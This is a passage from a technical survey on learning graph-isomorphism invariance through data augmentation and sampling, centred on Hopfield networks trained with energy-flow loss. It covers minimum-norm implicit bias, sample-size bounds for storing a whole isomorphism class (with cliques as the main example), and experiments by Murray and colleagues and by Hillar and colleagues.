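The squared-sum model trained on the single edge shows how individual networks differ from the average. On a graph with two edges, each trained model outputs 4 if the two weights have the same sign and 0 if they don't, with equal probability. The expected output is 2 for every labelled copy. The average of 100 models typically differs from 2 by about 0.2, so a finite ensemble is only approximately invariant. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* also notes that training many separate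 networks can take a lot of computation.

### Replacing all relabellings with a sample

When full augmentation is too expensive, training usually draws new random relabellings at each step. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, study an alternative in which training draws one sample of $m$ transformations at the start and reuses it at every step. They prove that gradient descent on this sample reaches, with high probability, a point where the gradient of the fully augmented loss has length at most $\varepsilon$. The sample size needed is

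$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\log|G|}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for a fixed probability of failure. Standard guarantees for drawing new transformations at every step require $O(1/\varepsilon^4)$ draws.

A fixed sample may give an accurate gradient at one parameter setting but not at another, and training on it could move the parameters towards settings where the gradient is inaccurate. Tahmasebi and Weber therefore bound the gradient error at all parameter settings at once. They assume that the loss gradients, as functions of the input, belong to a common reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of well-behaved functions, and that their average norm in that space is bounded.

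For 20 nodes, $\log|G|$ is only about 42. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the unspecified constants ignored, the formulas give about 4,200 relabellings for the fixed sample and 10,000 for fresh draws. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, they give about 1,060 and 625, so the fixed sample needs fewer draws only when high accuracy is needed. These figures don't include the computation used in training, which still evaluates all $m$ copies of every graph at every step when the sample is fixed. Since a computer can generate a random relabelling quickly, saving draws matters less for graphs than for problems where valid transformations are hard to find.

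A model can have a small gradient on the fully augmented loss without being invariant. The squared-sum model at $(1,1,-1)$ has zero gradient on all relabellings of the single edge, but its output on two-edge graphs depends on the numbering. A proof that a few relabellings can produce invariance also has to determine which solution training reaches.

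## A proof that a few relabellings can suffice: Hopfield networks

Theory shows that gradient descent on a Hopfield network with a suitable loss approaches the minimum-norm solution for the training graphs. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Murray and colleagues prove that if the training set contains enough random relabellings of one graph, this solution also stores all the relabellings missing from the training set, even though the network's design does not enforce invariance. The number of relabellings that suffices grows only polynomially with the number of nodes. For small graphs, however, it can be far larger than the isomorphism class, as it is for 10-cliques on 20 nodes, which the paper tests experimentally.

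### How the network stores a graph

Each of the $n$ units of a Hopfield network is either on (1) or off (0). In *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks*, Hillar and Tran (2014) used one unit for each possible edge of a graph, as Murray and colleagues do, so the network's state is the graph's edge vector.

The energy $\tfrac12x^{\top}Wx+b^{\top}x$ adds up the biases $b_j$ of the units that are on and the weights $W_{jl}$ between them. The network visits its units in a fixed order and computes for each unit $j$

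$$s_j=\sum_{l}W_{jl}\,x_l+b_j,$$

which is the energy with unit $j$ on minus the energy with it off. If $s_j$ is negative, the unit switches on or stays on. Otherwise it switches off or stays off. No update raises the energy, and after finitely many updates the network reaches a state that no longer changes. Such a state is a stored pattern.

For example, a network for four-node graphs has all weights equal to 2 and all biases equal to $-5$, and it starts from the graph with edges 12 and 23. The unit for edge 12 computes $2-5=-3$ and stays on. The unit for edge 13 computes $4-5=-1$ and switches on. Three edges are now present, so the unit for edge 14 computes $6-5=1$ and stays off. None of the remaining units changes, and the network stops at the triangle 12, 13, 23.

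If a network strictly memorizes a graph, changing any one entry raises the energy, so the graph is a stored pattern. A stored pattern can fail to be strictly memorized only when some $s_j$ is zero.

### Memorization as a set of linear inequalities

Changing entry $j$ of a graph $x$ affects only the terms of the energy that contain $x_j$. The energy therefore changes by

$$\Delta_j(x)=(1-2x_j)\Bigl(\sum_l W_{jl}\,x_l+b_j\Bigr).$$

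This is the energy gap at entry $j$. The factor $1-2x_j$ is 1 for a missing edge and $-1$ for a present one. For a given graph, the gap is linear in the weights and biases, so strict memorization amounts to $n$ linear inequalities, $\Delta_j(x)>0$. Multiplying all the parameters by a positive number does not change which patterns the network stores, so we can require $\Delta_j(x)\ge1$ instead.

We collect the parameters in one vector $\omega$, which contains the biases and $\sqrt2$ times each weight. Because each weight appears twice in $W$, the factor $\sqrt2$ makes the squared length of $\omega$ equal to the sum of the squares of all entries of $W$ and $b$. The inequalities become $\langle u_j(x),\omega\rangle\ge1$, where the vector $u_j(x)$ depends only on the graph.

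Graphs on three nodes are small enough to solve by hand. Call the possible edges $p=12$, $q=13$ and $r=23$. For the graph with the single edge $p$, the inequalities are

$$-b_p\ge1,\qquad W_{pq}+b_q\ge1,\qquad W_{pr}+b_r\ge1.$$

The minimum-norm solution has $b_p=-1$, $b_q=b_r=2/3$, $W_{pq}=W_{pr}=1/3$ and $W_{qr}=0$. It depends on the numbering because it treats $p$ differently from $q$ and $r$. If we require the inequalities for all three labelled copies, the minimum-norm solution has all weights equal to 2 and all biases equal to $-1$, so it is invariant.

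On 20 nodes, a graph gives 190 inequalities in 18,145 parameters. Many parameter settings therefore satisfy the inequalities from a small sample of copies, and there is no reason to expect most of these settings to satisfy those from other copies. Whether the trained network does so depends on which setting the training method produces.

### The energy-flow loss

Energy-flow training minimizes

$$L(\omega)=\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\bigl(-\Delta_j(x)\bigr),$$

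where $x$ runs over the training graphs. The loss is convex because each term is the exponential of a linear function. Once it falls below 1, every term is below 1 and every gap is positive, so the network strictly memorizes the whole training set.

In *Hidden Hypergraphs, Error-Correcting Codes, and Critical Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Hillar, Chan and colleagues (2021) connect a version of this loss, with half the energy difference in the exponent, to fitting a probability distribution in which lower-energy states are more probable. Fitting this distribution directly requires a sum over all $2^n$ states, but the energy flow needs only $n$ terms per training graph. They prove that a small energy flow keeps the data close to the model's distribution, up to a factor that depends on the network.

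### Why training turns towards the minimum-norm solution

If a network strictly memorizes the training graphs, doubling its parameters doubles every gap and lowers the loss. The loss can approach zero but never reach it, so the parameters grow without limit during training. What the network stores depends only on their direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found this direction for linear classifiers with exponential or logistic loss. Their theorem applies here because the energy gaps are linear in $\omega$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size, from any starting point,

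$$\omega(t)=\hat\omega\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat\omega$ is the minimum-norm solution for the training set and $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$.

The reason lies in the gradient. Each step adds a multiple of

$$\sum_x\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j(x)}\,u_j(x)$$

to the parameters. As the gaps grow, the terms with the smallest gaps come to dominate this sum. Assuming that the direction of $\omega(t)$ settles down, it must be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the vectors $u_j(x)$ whose gaps are smallest. Rescaled so that the smallest gap is 1, such a combination meets the optimality conditions for the minimum-norm problem, which has only one solution. Soudry and colleagues also prove that the direction does settle down.

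Training approaches this direction very slowly. For most datasets the error in the direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the norm, with a slow rotation towards the limiting direction.

The three-node example shows how slow this is. With the single training graph $p$ and all parameters starting at zero, gradient flow gives a gap of $\log(1+t)$ at the present edge and $\log(1+1.5t)$ at each of the two missing edges. In the minimum-norm solution all three gaps are equal, so the ratio of a missing-edge gap to the present-edge gap would be 1. Under gradient flow this ratio is 1.059 at $t=1{,}000$ and still 1.029 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, although the loss falls from 0.0023 to 0.0000023 between those times.

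The result depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different direction. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that for linear models with exponential loss, dividing each step by the gradient's size improves the rate to $\log t/\sqrt t$. They also show that the minimum-norm limit fails for losses with polynomial tails.

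For Hopfield networks, the question is whether the minimum-norm solution for a few copies of a graph satisfies the inequalities for all its copies. In the three-node example, training on two of the three copies is not enough. Training on $p$ and $q$ gives $b_r=0.8$, so removing the edge from the third copy lowers the energy by 0.8, and the network does not store that copy.

### Networks that store a whole isomorphism class

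For any number of edges $m$, Murray and colleagues set every weight to 2 and every bias to $1-2m$. In a graph with $m$ edges, the unit for a missing edge computes $2m+1-2m=1$, and the unit for a present edge computes $2(m-1)+1-2m=-1$. Every energy gap is therefore 1, and the network strictly memorizes the graph. The same calculation holds for every relabelling of the graph, so a Hopfield network can store any isomorphism class.

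It also works for every other graph with $m$ edges. A graph with $s$ edges has energy $(s-m)^2-m^2$, which is lowest when $s=m$. The four-node network with weights 2 and biases $-5$ is the case $m=3$, and it stores all 20 graphs with three edges: the paths, the stars and the triangles. It completed edges 12 and 23 into a triangle because 13 came next in the order. Such a network treats isomorphic graphs alike but cannot distinguish non-isomorphic graphs with the same number of edges. With 20 nodes and $m=45$, the network stores about $10^{44}$ graphs.

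More selective networks exist for cliques. A $k$-clique here is a graph in which $k$ nodes all have edges to one another and the other nodes have none. Each edge in the clique shares a node with $2(k-2)$ other edges. A missing edge shares a node with $k-1$ of the clique's edges if one of its ends is in the clique, and with none if neither end is. For $k=10$, these numbers are 16, 9 and 0, so a unit can compute whether its edge belongs to the clique by comparing the number of neighbouring edges with a threshold between 9 and 16.

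Hillar and Tran built networks of this kind by minimizing the energy flow over all cliques, with the weights between disjoint edges fixed at zero. When $v=2k-2$, the threshold falls exactly halfway, at 12.5 for $k=10$. If noise flips each entry of a clique's edge vector independently with probability $p<1/4$, one pass through the units restores the clique with probability approaching 1 as $k$ grows. A different threshold extends this to any $p<1/2$. A Hopfield network with 190 units can store at most about 380 dense random patterns, but there are 184,756 ten-cliques on 20 nodes.

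Murray and colleagues use another construction, with weight $-10/k$ between edges that share a node, weight $38/k^2$ between disjoint edges, and no bias. It strictly memorizes all $k$-cliques for $k\ge5$. For $k=10$ the weights are $-1$ and 0.38. On 20 nodes, this network strictly memorizes every clique with 8 to 13 nodes, not only the 10-cliques.

The advantage of this construction is its small norm, which means a smaller sample is sufficient. For 10-cliques on 20 nodes, the squared norm is about 11,000, compared with 1.6 million for the network that counts edges. If the clique takes up a fixed fraction of the nodes, the squared norm grows in proportion to $v$, whereas for the edge-counting network it grows like $v^6$.

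### A one-sided test for non-isomorphism

Murray and colleagues also describe a test that can prove two graphs non-isomorphic. The test trains a three-parameter invariant network on the first graph and checks that the network strictly memorizes it. Because the network is invariant, it then stores every relabelling of that graph. If the second graph is not a stored pattern, it is not one of these relabellings, so the graphs are not isomorphic. If it is a stored pattern, the test returns "unknown", because the network may also store graphs from other isomorphism classes.

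Suppose the first graph is a triangle plus an isolated node and the second is the path with edges 12, 23 and 34. Gradient descent turns the three parameters towards a weight of $-0.4$ between edges that share a node, a weight of 2 between disjoint edges, and a bias of $-0.2$. On the path, the unit for edge 12 computes $-0.4+2-0.2=1.4$ and switches off, which proves that the graphs are not isomorphic. If the graphs are swapped, the test always returns "unknown", because any invariant network that strictly memorizes the path also satisfies the inequalities for the triangle.

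The test can never separate the six-node ring from two triangles. An invariant network uses only the total number of edges and, for each possible edge, whether it is present and how many present edges touch it, and these values match for the two graphs. Comparing lists of these values would separate every pair the test separates, without any training. The test is therefore interesting mainly as an application of the storage result.

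### What the December 2025 version proved

The first version of the paper already bounded how often the minimum-norm solution fails on a new random copy of the graph. Let $\omega^*$ be the minimum-norm solution for the whole class. If the training set contains on the order of

$$\frac{n\,m\,\|\omega^*\|^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

independent random copies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained solution stores a new copy with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For cliques that take up a fixed fraction of the nodes, the number of copies is of order $v^5$ for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The proof uses a standard argument from learning theory: the sample solution is never longer than $\omega^*$, and linear functions with short parameter vectors have limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

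This guarantee allows exceptions. In a class with $M$ equally likely members, a failure rate of $1/M$ means that the network misses one of them. Ruling out every exception requires $\varepsilon<1/M$, and the formula then gives a sample size of more than $M^2$.

The first version also studied how close training gets to the fixed subspace, but for a simpler problem that replaces all the inequalities with a single one requiring the average gap to be at least 1. For cliques, on the order of $v^3$ samples bring the solution of this problem close to the subspace. This does not guarantee that the network stores anything, because some individual gaps can be negative even when the average is 1. Murray and colleagues left the original problem open because the set of allowed parameters can change abruptly from one sample to another.

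### From a sample to the whole class

The revision solves the original problem for samples drawn uniformly from one isomorphism class. The proof shows that the minimum-norm solution $\hat\omega$ on a sample of $N$ graphs is close to $\omega^*$, and that a solution close enough to $\omega^*$ stores the whole class.

By the averaging argument, $\omega^*$ is invariant. The optimality conditions also give it the form

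$$\omega^*=\sum_{x}\sum_j\alpha_{x,j}\,u_j(x),\qquad\alpha_{x,j}\ge0,$$

where $\alpha_{x,j}$ can be positive only if the gap $\Delta_j(x)$ is exactly 1 at $\omega^*$. These coefficients are the dual weights. Taking the inner product of both sides with $\omega^*$ shows that they add up to $\|\omega^*\|^2$.

Relabelling permutes the graphs and their inequalities but leaves $\omega^*$ unchanged, so it turns one valid set of dual weights into another. Averaging these sets over all relabellings gives each of the $M$ graphs the same total dual weight, $\|\omega^*\|^2/M$. In the three-node example, each graph's present edge has dual weight 5 and its two missing edges have dual weight 2 each. These add up to 9 per graph and 27 in all, which is the squared norm of the solution with weights 2 and biases $-1$.

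Now define the contribution of a graph as

$$g(x)=M\sum_j\alpha_{x,j}\,u_j(x).$$

The average of $g(x)$ over the whole class is $\omega^*$. For the graph with edge $p$, the contribution has $W_{pq}=W_{pr}=3$, $W_{qr}=0$ and biases $-15$, 6 and 6. This contribution is not invariant, but averaging it with those of the other two graphs gives $\omega^*$, with all weights equal to 2 and all biases equal to $-1$. The average contribution $g_N$ of a random sample of graphs is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\omega^*$.

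Gradient descent does not compute $g_N$, which depends on dual weights for the whole class. Murray and colleagues use it only to bound the error of $\hat\omega$, by proving that

$$\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|\le2\,\|g_N-\omega^*\|.$$

The proof of this inequality is short. Let $d=\hat\omega-\omega^*$. Since $\omega^*$ satisfies all the inequalities of the class, it satisfies those of the sample, and $\hat\omega$ cannot be longer than it. Expanding $\|\omega^*+d\|^2\le\|\omega^*\|^2$ gives

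$$\langle\omega^*,d\rangle\le-\tfrac12\|d\|^2.$$

Next consider $\langle g_N,d\rangle$. It is a sum over the sampled graphs' inequalities, each multiplied by its dual weight and a positive constant. Wherever the dual weight is positive, the gap is exactly 1 at $\omega^*$ and at least 1 at $\hat\omega$, so $\langle u_j(x),d\rangle\ge0$. Hence $\langle g_N,d\rangle\ge0$, and subtracting the first inequality gives

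$$\langle g_N-\omega^*,d\rangle\ge\tfrac12\|d\|^2.$$

The left side is at most $\|g_N-\omega^*\|\,\|d\|$, and dividing by $\|d\|/2$ gives the result. For the sample consisting of $p$ and $q$, the true distance between $\hat\omega$ and $\omega^*$ is 4.0, and the bound is 17.5.

The rest of the proof is about averages of independent random vectors. No contribution is further than $2\|\omega^*\|^2R$ from $\omega^*$, where $R=\sqrt{m/2+1}$, as in the earlier bound for parameters near the fixed subspace, is the length of the longest $u_j(x)$. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for vectors then gives

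$$\Pr\bigl(\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|>t\bigr)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{N\,t^2}{32\,\|\omega^*\|^4R^2}\right).$$

At $\omega^*$, every gap in the class is at least 1. Moving to $\hat\omega$ lowers a gap by at most $R\,\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|$. If the distance is at most $1/(2R)$, every gap is therefore at least 1/2, and the network strictly memorizes the whole class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this happens when

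$$N\ge128\,\|\omega^*\|^4R^4\log(2/\delta).$$

This bound does not depend on the size of the class, because the dual weights are equal. If a few graphs had most of the dual weight, a random sample would probably miss them, and the average contribution would be a poor estimate. The argument works for the orbit of any pattern under any group of permutations of its entries, as long as a Hopfield network can strictly memorize the orbit.

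The edge-counting network gives the bound $\|\omega^*\|^2 \le 4n(n-1)+n(1-2m)^2$, so a sample of size polynomial in $v$ suffices for every isomorphism class. But for graphs with a fixed fraction of the possible edges, this estimate gives a sample size of order $v^{16}$. At $v=20$, $v^{16}$ is about $7\times10^{20}$, which is more than the $20!$ relabellings.

### Cliques and the 2021 conjecture

For cliques that take up a fixed fraction of the nodes, $\|\omega^*\|^2$ grows at most like $v$ and $R^2$ like $v^2$, so the general bound is of order $v^6$. Murray and colleagues improve it to $v^4$ by examining the dual weights. A clique's inequalities fall into three types: those for edges inside the clique, those for missing edges with one end in it, and those for missing edges outside it. Relabellings that keep the clique in place can exchange any two inequalities of the same type, so they have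 the same dual weight. Each type has on the order of $v^2$ members, which limits each inequality's dual weight. The contributions are then within order $v$ of $\omega^*$, rather than order $v^2$ as in the general argument.

Getting within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\omega^*$, and therefore of the fixed subspace, takes on the order of $v^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Storing every clique takes more samples because the allowed distance, $1/(2R)$, shrinks as the graph grows.

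Hillar and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, for energy-flow training on $k$-cliques with $v=2k$ nodes, the critical number of training samples divided by the number of cliques decreases exponentially with $v$. The number of cliques grows almost like $2^v$, so a polynomial sample is an exponentially small fraction of it. This proves the conjecture for the exact minimum-norm solution, but the conjecture itself is about networks after actual training, which have not fully reached that solution.

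### The bound for 10-cliques on 20 nodes

A bound of order $v^4$ can still be useless for small graphs if the constants are large. For 10-cliques on 20 nodes, $m=45$ and $R^2=23.5$, and the paper's clique construction has a squared norm of about 11,038. With a failure probability of 5%, the general formula gives

$$N\ge128\times11{,}038^2\times23.5^2\times\log40\approx3\times10^{13}.$$

The class has 184,756 members. About 2.8 million random draws would already include all of them with a probability of at least 95%, and the network would then store the whole class simply because it had trained on every member.

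Part of the excess comes from the construction, whose norm is larger than necessary. Since $\omega^*$ is invariant, we can find it exactly by solving for three numbers. Its weights are about $-0.199$ for edges that share a node and 0.076 for disjoint edges, its bias is about 0.073, and its squared norm is only 439. This lowers the general bound to about $5\times10^{10}$. We can also compute the dual weights and use the actual distance of 238 between a contribution and $\omega^*$ instead of the general limit of about 4,260. This lowers the bound to about $1.6\times10^8$, which is still more than 800 times the size of the class.

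The same calculations for 20-cliques on 40 nodes give a different picture:

| | 10-cliques, 20 nodes | 20-cliques, 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the class | 184,756 | $1.4\times10^{11}$ |
| General bound, norm of the clique construction | $3\times10^{13}$ | $1.7\times10^{15}$ |
| General bound, exact norm | $5\times10^{10}$ | $2.4\times10^{12}$ |
| Bound with exact dual weights | $1.6\times10^{8}$ | $1.9\times10^{9}$ |

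On 40 nodes, the sharpest of these bounds is about 1.4% of the class, or two billion graphs. The theorem therefore guarantees generalization to unseen cliques there, but only from an impractically large training set. Murray and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 600 of the 10-cliques on 20 nodes, and the bound cannot explain any generalization from samples of that size. The proof assumes the worst case at several points, for example by allowing the whole error $\hat\omega-\omega^*$ to lie in the direction that lowers a gap the most.

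The older guarantee for new random copies is no better at this size. With the exact norm and the constants from its proof, it requires about 1.6 billion samples to ensure that a new 10-clique is stored with 90% probability.

### What the theorem assumes

The training graphs must be independent, uniform draws from the class. This is easy to arrange when relabelling one known graph, because a uniformly random relabelling makes every labelled copy equally likely. Graphs collected from real sources may be numbered by some convention, and the theorem doesn't cover those, or noisy copies.

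All the graphs must belong to a single isomorphism class. With two classes, relabelling can even out the dual weights within each class, but it cannot move weight from one class to the other. If most of the dual weight belongs to a class that is rare in the data, a sample may estimate it poorly. Murray and colleagues leave combinations of classes to future work. Most practical tasks, such as predicting a property of many molecules, involve a very large number of classes.

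The theorem is also about the exact minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches only in the limit. It remains open how many training steps are enough to store the whole class. For new random copies, the paper bounds the failure probability after $t$ steps. This bound has an extra term of order $\sqrt m\,\|\omega^*\|/\log t$, up to slowly growing factors. For 10-cliques on 20 nodes, $\sqrt m\,\|\omega^*\|$ is about 140, so if we ignore the unspecified constant, getting this term below 0.1 takes around $e^{1400}$ steps. Murray and colleagues suspect that the slow convergence matters little in practice, because a network can satisfy all the inequalities long before its direction converges.

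## Experiments with Hopfield networks trained on graph classes

The sharpest known bound requires about 160 million training graphs to guarantee that a network stores every 10-clique on 20 nodes. Far smaller samples work in experiments, as researchers observed years before there was a proof.

### Storing cliques from a tiny sample

Hillar and Tran trained networks on random $k$-cliques in graphs with 48, 64 and 80 nodes, with $k$ equal to half the number of nodes. The largest network had 3,160 units and 4,994,380 weights and biases. They minimized the energy flow with L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. For each sample size, they trained 50 networks on different samples and tested each on 1,000 new random cliques. They counted a clique as stored if no unit changed when the network started from it.

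Once the sample reached a critical size, the networks stored all the new cliques, even though the sample was a tiny fraction of the class. There are about $10^{23}$ 40-cliques on 80 nodes. The samples that Hillar and Tran examined most closely contained 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of them, so even the largest included only about one clique in $10^{19}$.

As the sample grew, the parameters clustered around three values: one for the weights between edges that share a node, one for the weights between disjoint edges, and one for the biases. This is the pattern of the fixed subspace, although the parameters were not constrained to share values.

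The parameters matter because 1,000 tests can easily miss rare failures among $10^{23}$ cliques, whereas a network whose parameters are close enough to the fixed subspace stores every clique if it stores one with a large enough energy gap.

The later theorem does not fully explain these runs, even for very large samples, because it concerns the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent approaches that solution, but Hillar and Tran used L-BFGS.

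### Removing noise from cliques

Hillar and Tran also trained a network with 8,128 units on 50,000 random 64-cliques in 128-node graphs, out of about $2.4\times10^{37}$ possible. They flipped each entry of a clique's edge vector with probability $p$, ran the network until it stopped changing, and checked whether it had restored the original clique. They compared the trained network with two three-parameter networks whose weights they had calculated, and reported robust storage in all three.

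Hillar and Tran's printed examples have noise levels of 15% and 20%, or about 1,219 and 1,625 wrong entries out of 8,128. Some runs ended at graphs that were not cliques. Hillar and Tran explain that the networks remove edges with few neighbouring edges and add edges between nodes that already have many, so they can also settle on graphs such as stars.

One of the calculated networks illustrates the effect of noise. It gives weight 0.0107 to neighbouring edges and switches a unit on if the sum exceeds 1, so a unit switches on when at least 94 present edges touch its edge. In a clean 64-clique, 124 present edges touch each clique edge, and 63 touch each missing edge with one end in the clique. Noise at level $p$ hardly changes the count for clique edges, but raises the count for these missing edges to $63+126p$ on average. At 15% noise the average is 82, and about 2% of the 4,096 missing edges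 start above the threshold. At 20% noise the average is 88, and about 20% of them do.

Finding a clique that random changes have obscured is a version of the hidden clique problem in computer science. This version is easy because the clique contains half the nodes. At 15% noise, a node in the clique has about 63 edges and any other node has about 19, so counting the edges at each node would reveal the clique. The experiment is more interesting as a test of learning, because the network had trained only on clean cliques.

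Hillar, Tran and Koepsell (2012), in *Robust exponential binary pattern storage in Little-Hopfield networks*, had already built networks for this task without training them. Their network restored about 90% of 50-cliques on 100 nodes after random noise flipped, on average, a tenth of the 4,950 entries.

Murray and colleagues trained networks on the same class and tested them on 10,000 new cliques with 5% of the entries flipped. In the first version of their paper, they observed that the networks seemed to start correcting noise at about the same sample size as they started storing new cliques. The theorem covers only storage, so it does not guarantee error correction.

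### The share of cliques needed for training

In 2021, Hillar and colleagues measured how the critical sample size, at which a network stored half of 1,000 test cliques, depends on the size of the graph. They used graphs of 32, 48, 64 and 80 nodes, with cliques of about a half, a third and a quarter of the nodes, and ran five trials for each combination. The critical sample size divided by the number of cliques in the class fell roughly exponentially as the graphs grew, which led to their conjecture about critical learning.

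Most of the fall in the ratio comes from the growing number of cliques. For cliques that contain half the nodes, the class grows from $6.0\times10^{8}$ members on 32 nodes to $1.1\times10^{23}$ on 80 nodes. Even if the required sample had grown a thousandfold, the ratio would have fallen by a factor of more than $10^{11}$. The ratio is therefore good evidence that the required sample grows much more slowly than the class, but it is hard to tell from a plot of the ratio whether the sample grows like $v$ or like $v^4$.

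Hillar and colleagues also compared four learning rules on the 28 possible 6-cliques in eight-node graphs, with 500 trials. Energy-flow training generalized better than the three classical rules. The test set was all 28 cliques, including the training cliques, so a network that had only memorized 14 different cliques would still have scored 50%.

### Other graph families and learning rules

Murray and colleagues extended the experiments beyond cliques. Their quadratic-residue graphs link two numbered nodes if their numbers differ by a square modulo $v$, the number of nodes. The squares modulo 8 are 0, 1 and 4, so the eight-node graph is a ring with extra edges between opposite nodes. In a Johnson graph, each node stands for a set of fixed size, here three objects chosen from seven, and an edge links two sets that differ in one object.

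The table lists some of the graphs they used. The number of labelled copies follows from each graph's automorphisms.

| Graph | Nodes | Labelled copies | Test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartite, two groups of 4 | 8 | 35 | whole class |
| Quadratic-residue | 8 | 2,520 | whole class |
| Bipartite, two groups of 10 | 20 | 92,378 | 1,000 random copies |
| Bipartite, two groups of 16 | 32 | $3.0\times10^{8}$ | 10,000 new copies |
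| Ring of 16 plus 16 isolated nodes | 32 | $3.9\times10^{20}$ | 10,000 new copies |
| Chain of 16 plus 16 isolated nodes | 32 | $6.3\times10^{21}$ | 10,000 new copies |
| Johnson | 35 | $2.1\times10^{36}$ | 10,000 new copies |

On the graphs with 8 and 20 nodes, they compared three learning rules over 10 trials:

- **Energy-flow training** minimizes the exponential loss on energy gaps.
- **The perceptron rule** changes a unit's parameters only when the unit gives the wrong answer on a training graph.
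- **The delta rule** minimizes the squared difference between each unit's weighted sum and a target value.

All three rules stored every training graph but differed on new ones, so storing the training set does not determine how well a network generalizes. Energy-flow training seemed to reach higher test accuracy with fewer samples, and both it and the delta rule learned classes from a tiny fraction of the graphs in each class. The perceptron rule stops changing the parameters as soon as the network stores all the training graphs, so it does not continue toward a solution with larger energy gaps.

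The eight-node bipartite class is too small to separate generalization from memorization, because twenty random draws include about 44% of its 35 members on average. The 20-node test is more informative because the training samples cover only a small part of the class.

Training ran for at most 1,000 iterations, which supports the authors' suspicion that slow convergence towards the minimum-norm solution matters little in practice.

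### Where the delta rule leads

The delta rule failed on cliques with the Adam optimizer, within the range of settings that Murray and colleagues tried. Energy-flow training learned every class, and the choice of optimizer made little difference.

A calculation for 10-cliques on 20 nodes shows how differently the two rules behave. Suppose the delta rule's targets are $-1$ for a present edge and 1 for a missing one. The network that counts edges, with all weights 2 and all biases $-89$, is the only network that meets these targets exactly on every clique, because the conditions from the whole class determine all 190 parameters of each unit.

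A sample of slightly more than 190 random cliques will usually determine them too. If the delta rule reaches zero error on such a sample, the result must be the edge-counting network, which stores every graph with 45 edges. Energy-flow training moves towards the minimum-norm solution, which is much more selective.

The size of the biases may help explain the failure with Adam. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the step size at each iteration, so with a step size of 0.01 it can move a bias by only about 10 in 1,000 iterations. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a network could store all the cliques without meeting the targets exactly.

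Every node in the 20-node bipartite graph has the same number of edges, which leaves some of the parameters undetermined. Many networks therefore meet the targets exactly, including some with small weights and biases, so the delta rule does not have to change the parameters as much when they start near zero.

### How the required sample grows

Murray and colleagues estimated how quickly the required sample grows with the number of nodes, $v$. For each graph size, they found the smallest sample with which energy-flow training stored at least half of 1,000 test graphs, averaged over 10 trials. They fitted a line to the logarithm of this sample size against the logarithm of $v$.

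The slope was about 1.12 for cliques and 2.2 for quadratic-residue graphs. If these trends held, doubling the number of nodes would multiply the required sample size by about 2.2 for cliques and 4.6 for quadratic-residue graphs. Murray and colleagues warn that the slopes were fitted over a finite range of graph sizes, so they don't establish how the required sample size grows for large graphs.

The clique slope is far below the exponent of 4 in the theorem, but the theorem gives a sample size that is enough to store every clique with high probability, while the experiment required storing only half of the test cliques. Storing the last few cliques could require a sample that grows faster.

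The slope for quadratic-residue graphs is harder to interpret because their density changes irregularly with $v$. Each node has 14 neighbours in the 29-node graph but only 11 in the 32-node graph. The fitted slope could therefore depend on which sizes the experimenter includes. It is still plausible that these graphs are harder to learn than cliques, but Murray and colleagues have no explanation for why some classes are easier than others.

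### How the weights change with more samples

If training leads to invariance, the weights should separate into two groups, each with a single value. Murray and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights for the 32-node chain, the 32-node bipartite graph and the Johnson graph, using three sample sizes for each. As the sample size grew, the weights concentrated around two values.

Heatmaps also show the weight matrices of networks trained on 10 to 600 graphs, for 10-cliques and quadratic-residue graphs on 20 nodes. With energy-flow training, the pattern of which edges share a node became clearer as the sample grew. Weights trained with the delta rule also appeared to approach the fixed subspace. Since 600 cliques are only about 0.3% of the class, near-invariance requires far less than full augmentation.

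For some classes, Murray and colleagues plotted the average weight between edges that share a node, the average weight between disjoint edges, and the average bias. These curves are weaker evidence of invariance than the histograms, which show how much the individual weights vary. Taking the three averages is the same as projecting the parameters onto the fixed subspace, so the averages can stabilize while the individual weights still vary widely.

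The theory uses the network's distance to the fixed subspace, which neither kind of plot gives. For 10-cliques on 20 nodes, if every energy gap at one clique is at least 1, a distance below about 0.10 guarantees that the network stores every 10-clique. A histogram with two narrow peaks does not show that the distance is this small, because small deviations in 17,955 weights can add up.

### What test accuracy leaves out

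Test accuracy in these experiments measures how many members of the class a network stores, but not how many graphs outside the class it also stores. Even the edge-counting network would therefore get a perfect score on cliques.

A perfect score is still informative, because a Hopfield network cannot store every graph. The weighted sum at a unit does not depend on whether that unit is on. If two graphs differ in only one edge, the unit for that edge therefore takes the same state for both, and the network can store at most one of them. Measuring how selective a trained network is would require testing it on graphs from other classes with the same number of edges. Murray and colleagues leave the number of unwanted stored graphs to future work.

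The range of training data is also narrow. All the graphs are synthetic, and each network trains on clean, randomly relabelled copies of one graph. Most of the graphs are highly symmetric. Murray and colleagues report similar behaviour for many other classes, including those of random graphs, but in less detail. The experiments show that an unconstrained network can learn one such class from a small sample, but not whether it can learn many classes together.

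### Dense associative memories

A dense associative memory is a Hopfield-like network whose energy contains products of more than two units. It can store many more unrelated patterns than an ordinary Hopfield network. Murray and colleagues used Krotov and Hopfield's design with energy of degree 6. They trained it on 6-cliques in 12-node graphs and on 16-cliques in 32-node graphs, and averaged the results over four trials.

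Hopfield networks with energy-flow training generalized well to new cliques, but the dense associative memories did not. Murray and colleagues call the result preliminary. The models differed in both energy function and training method, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference in generalization.

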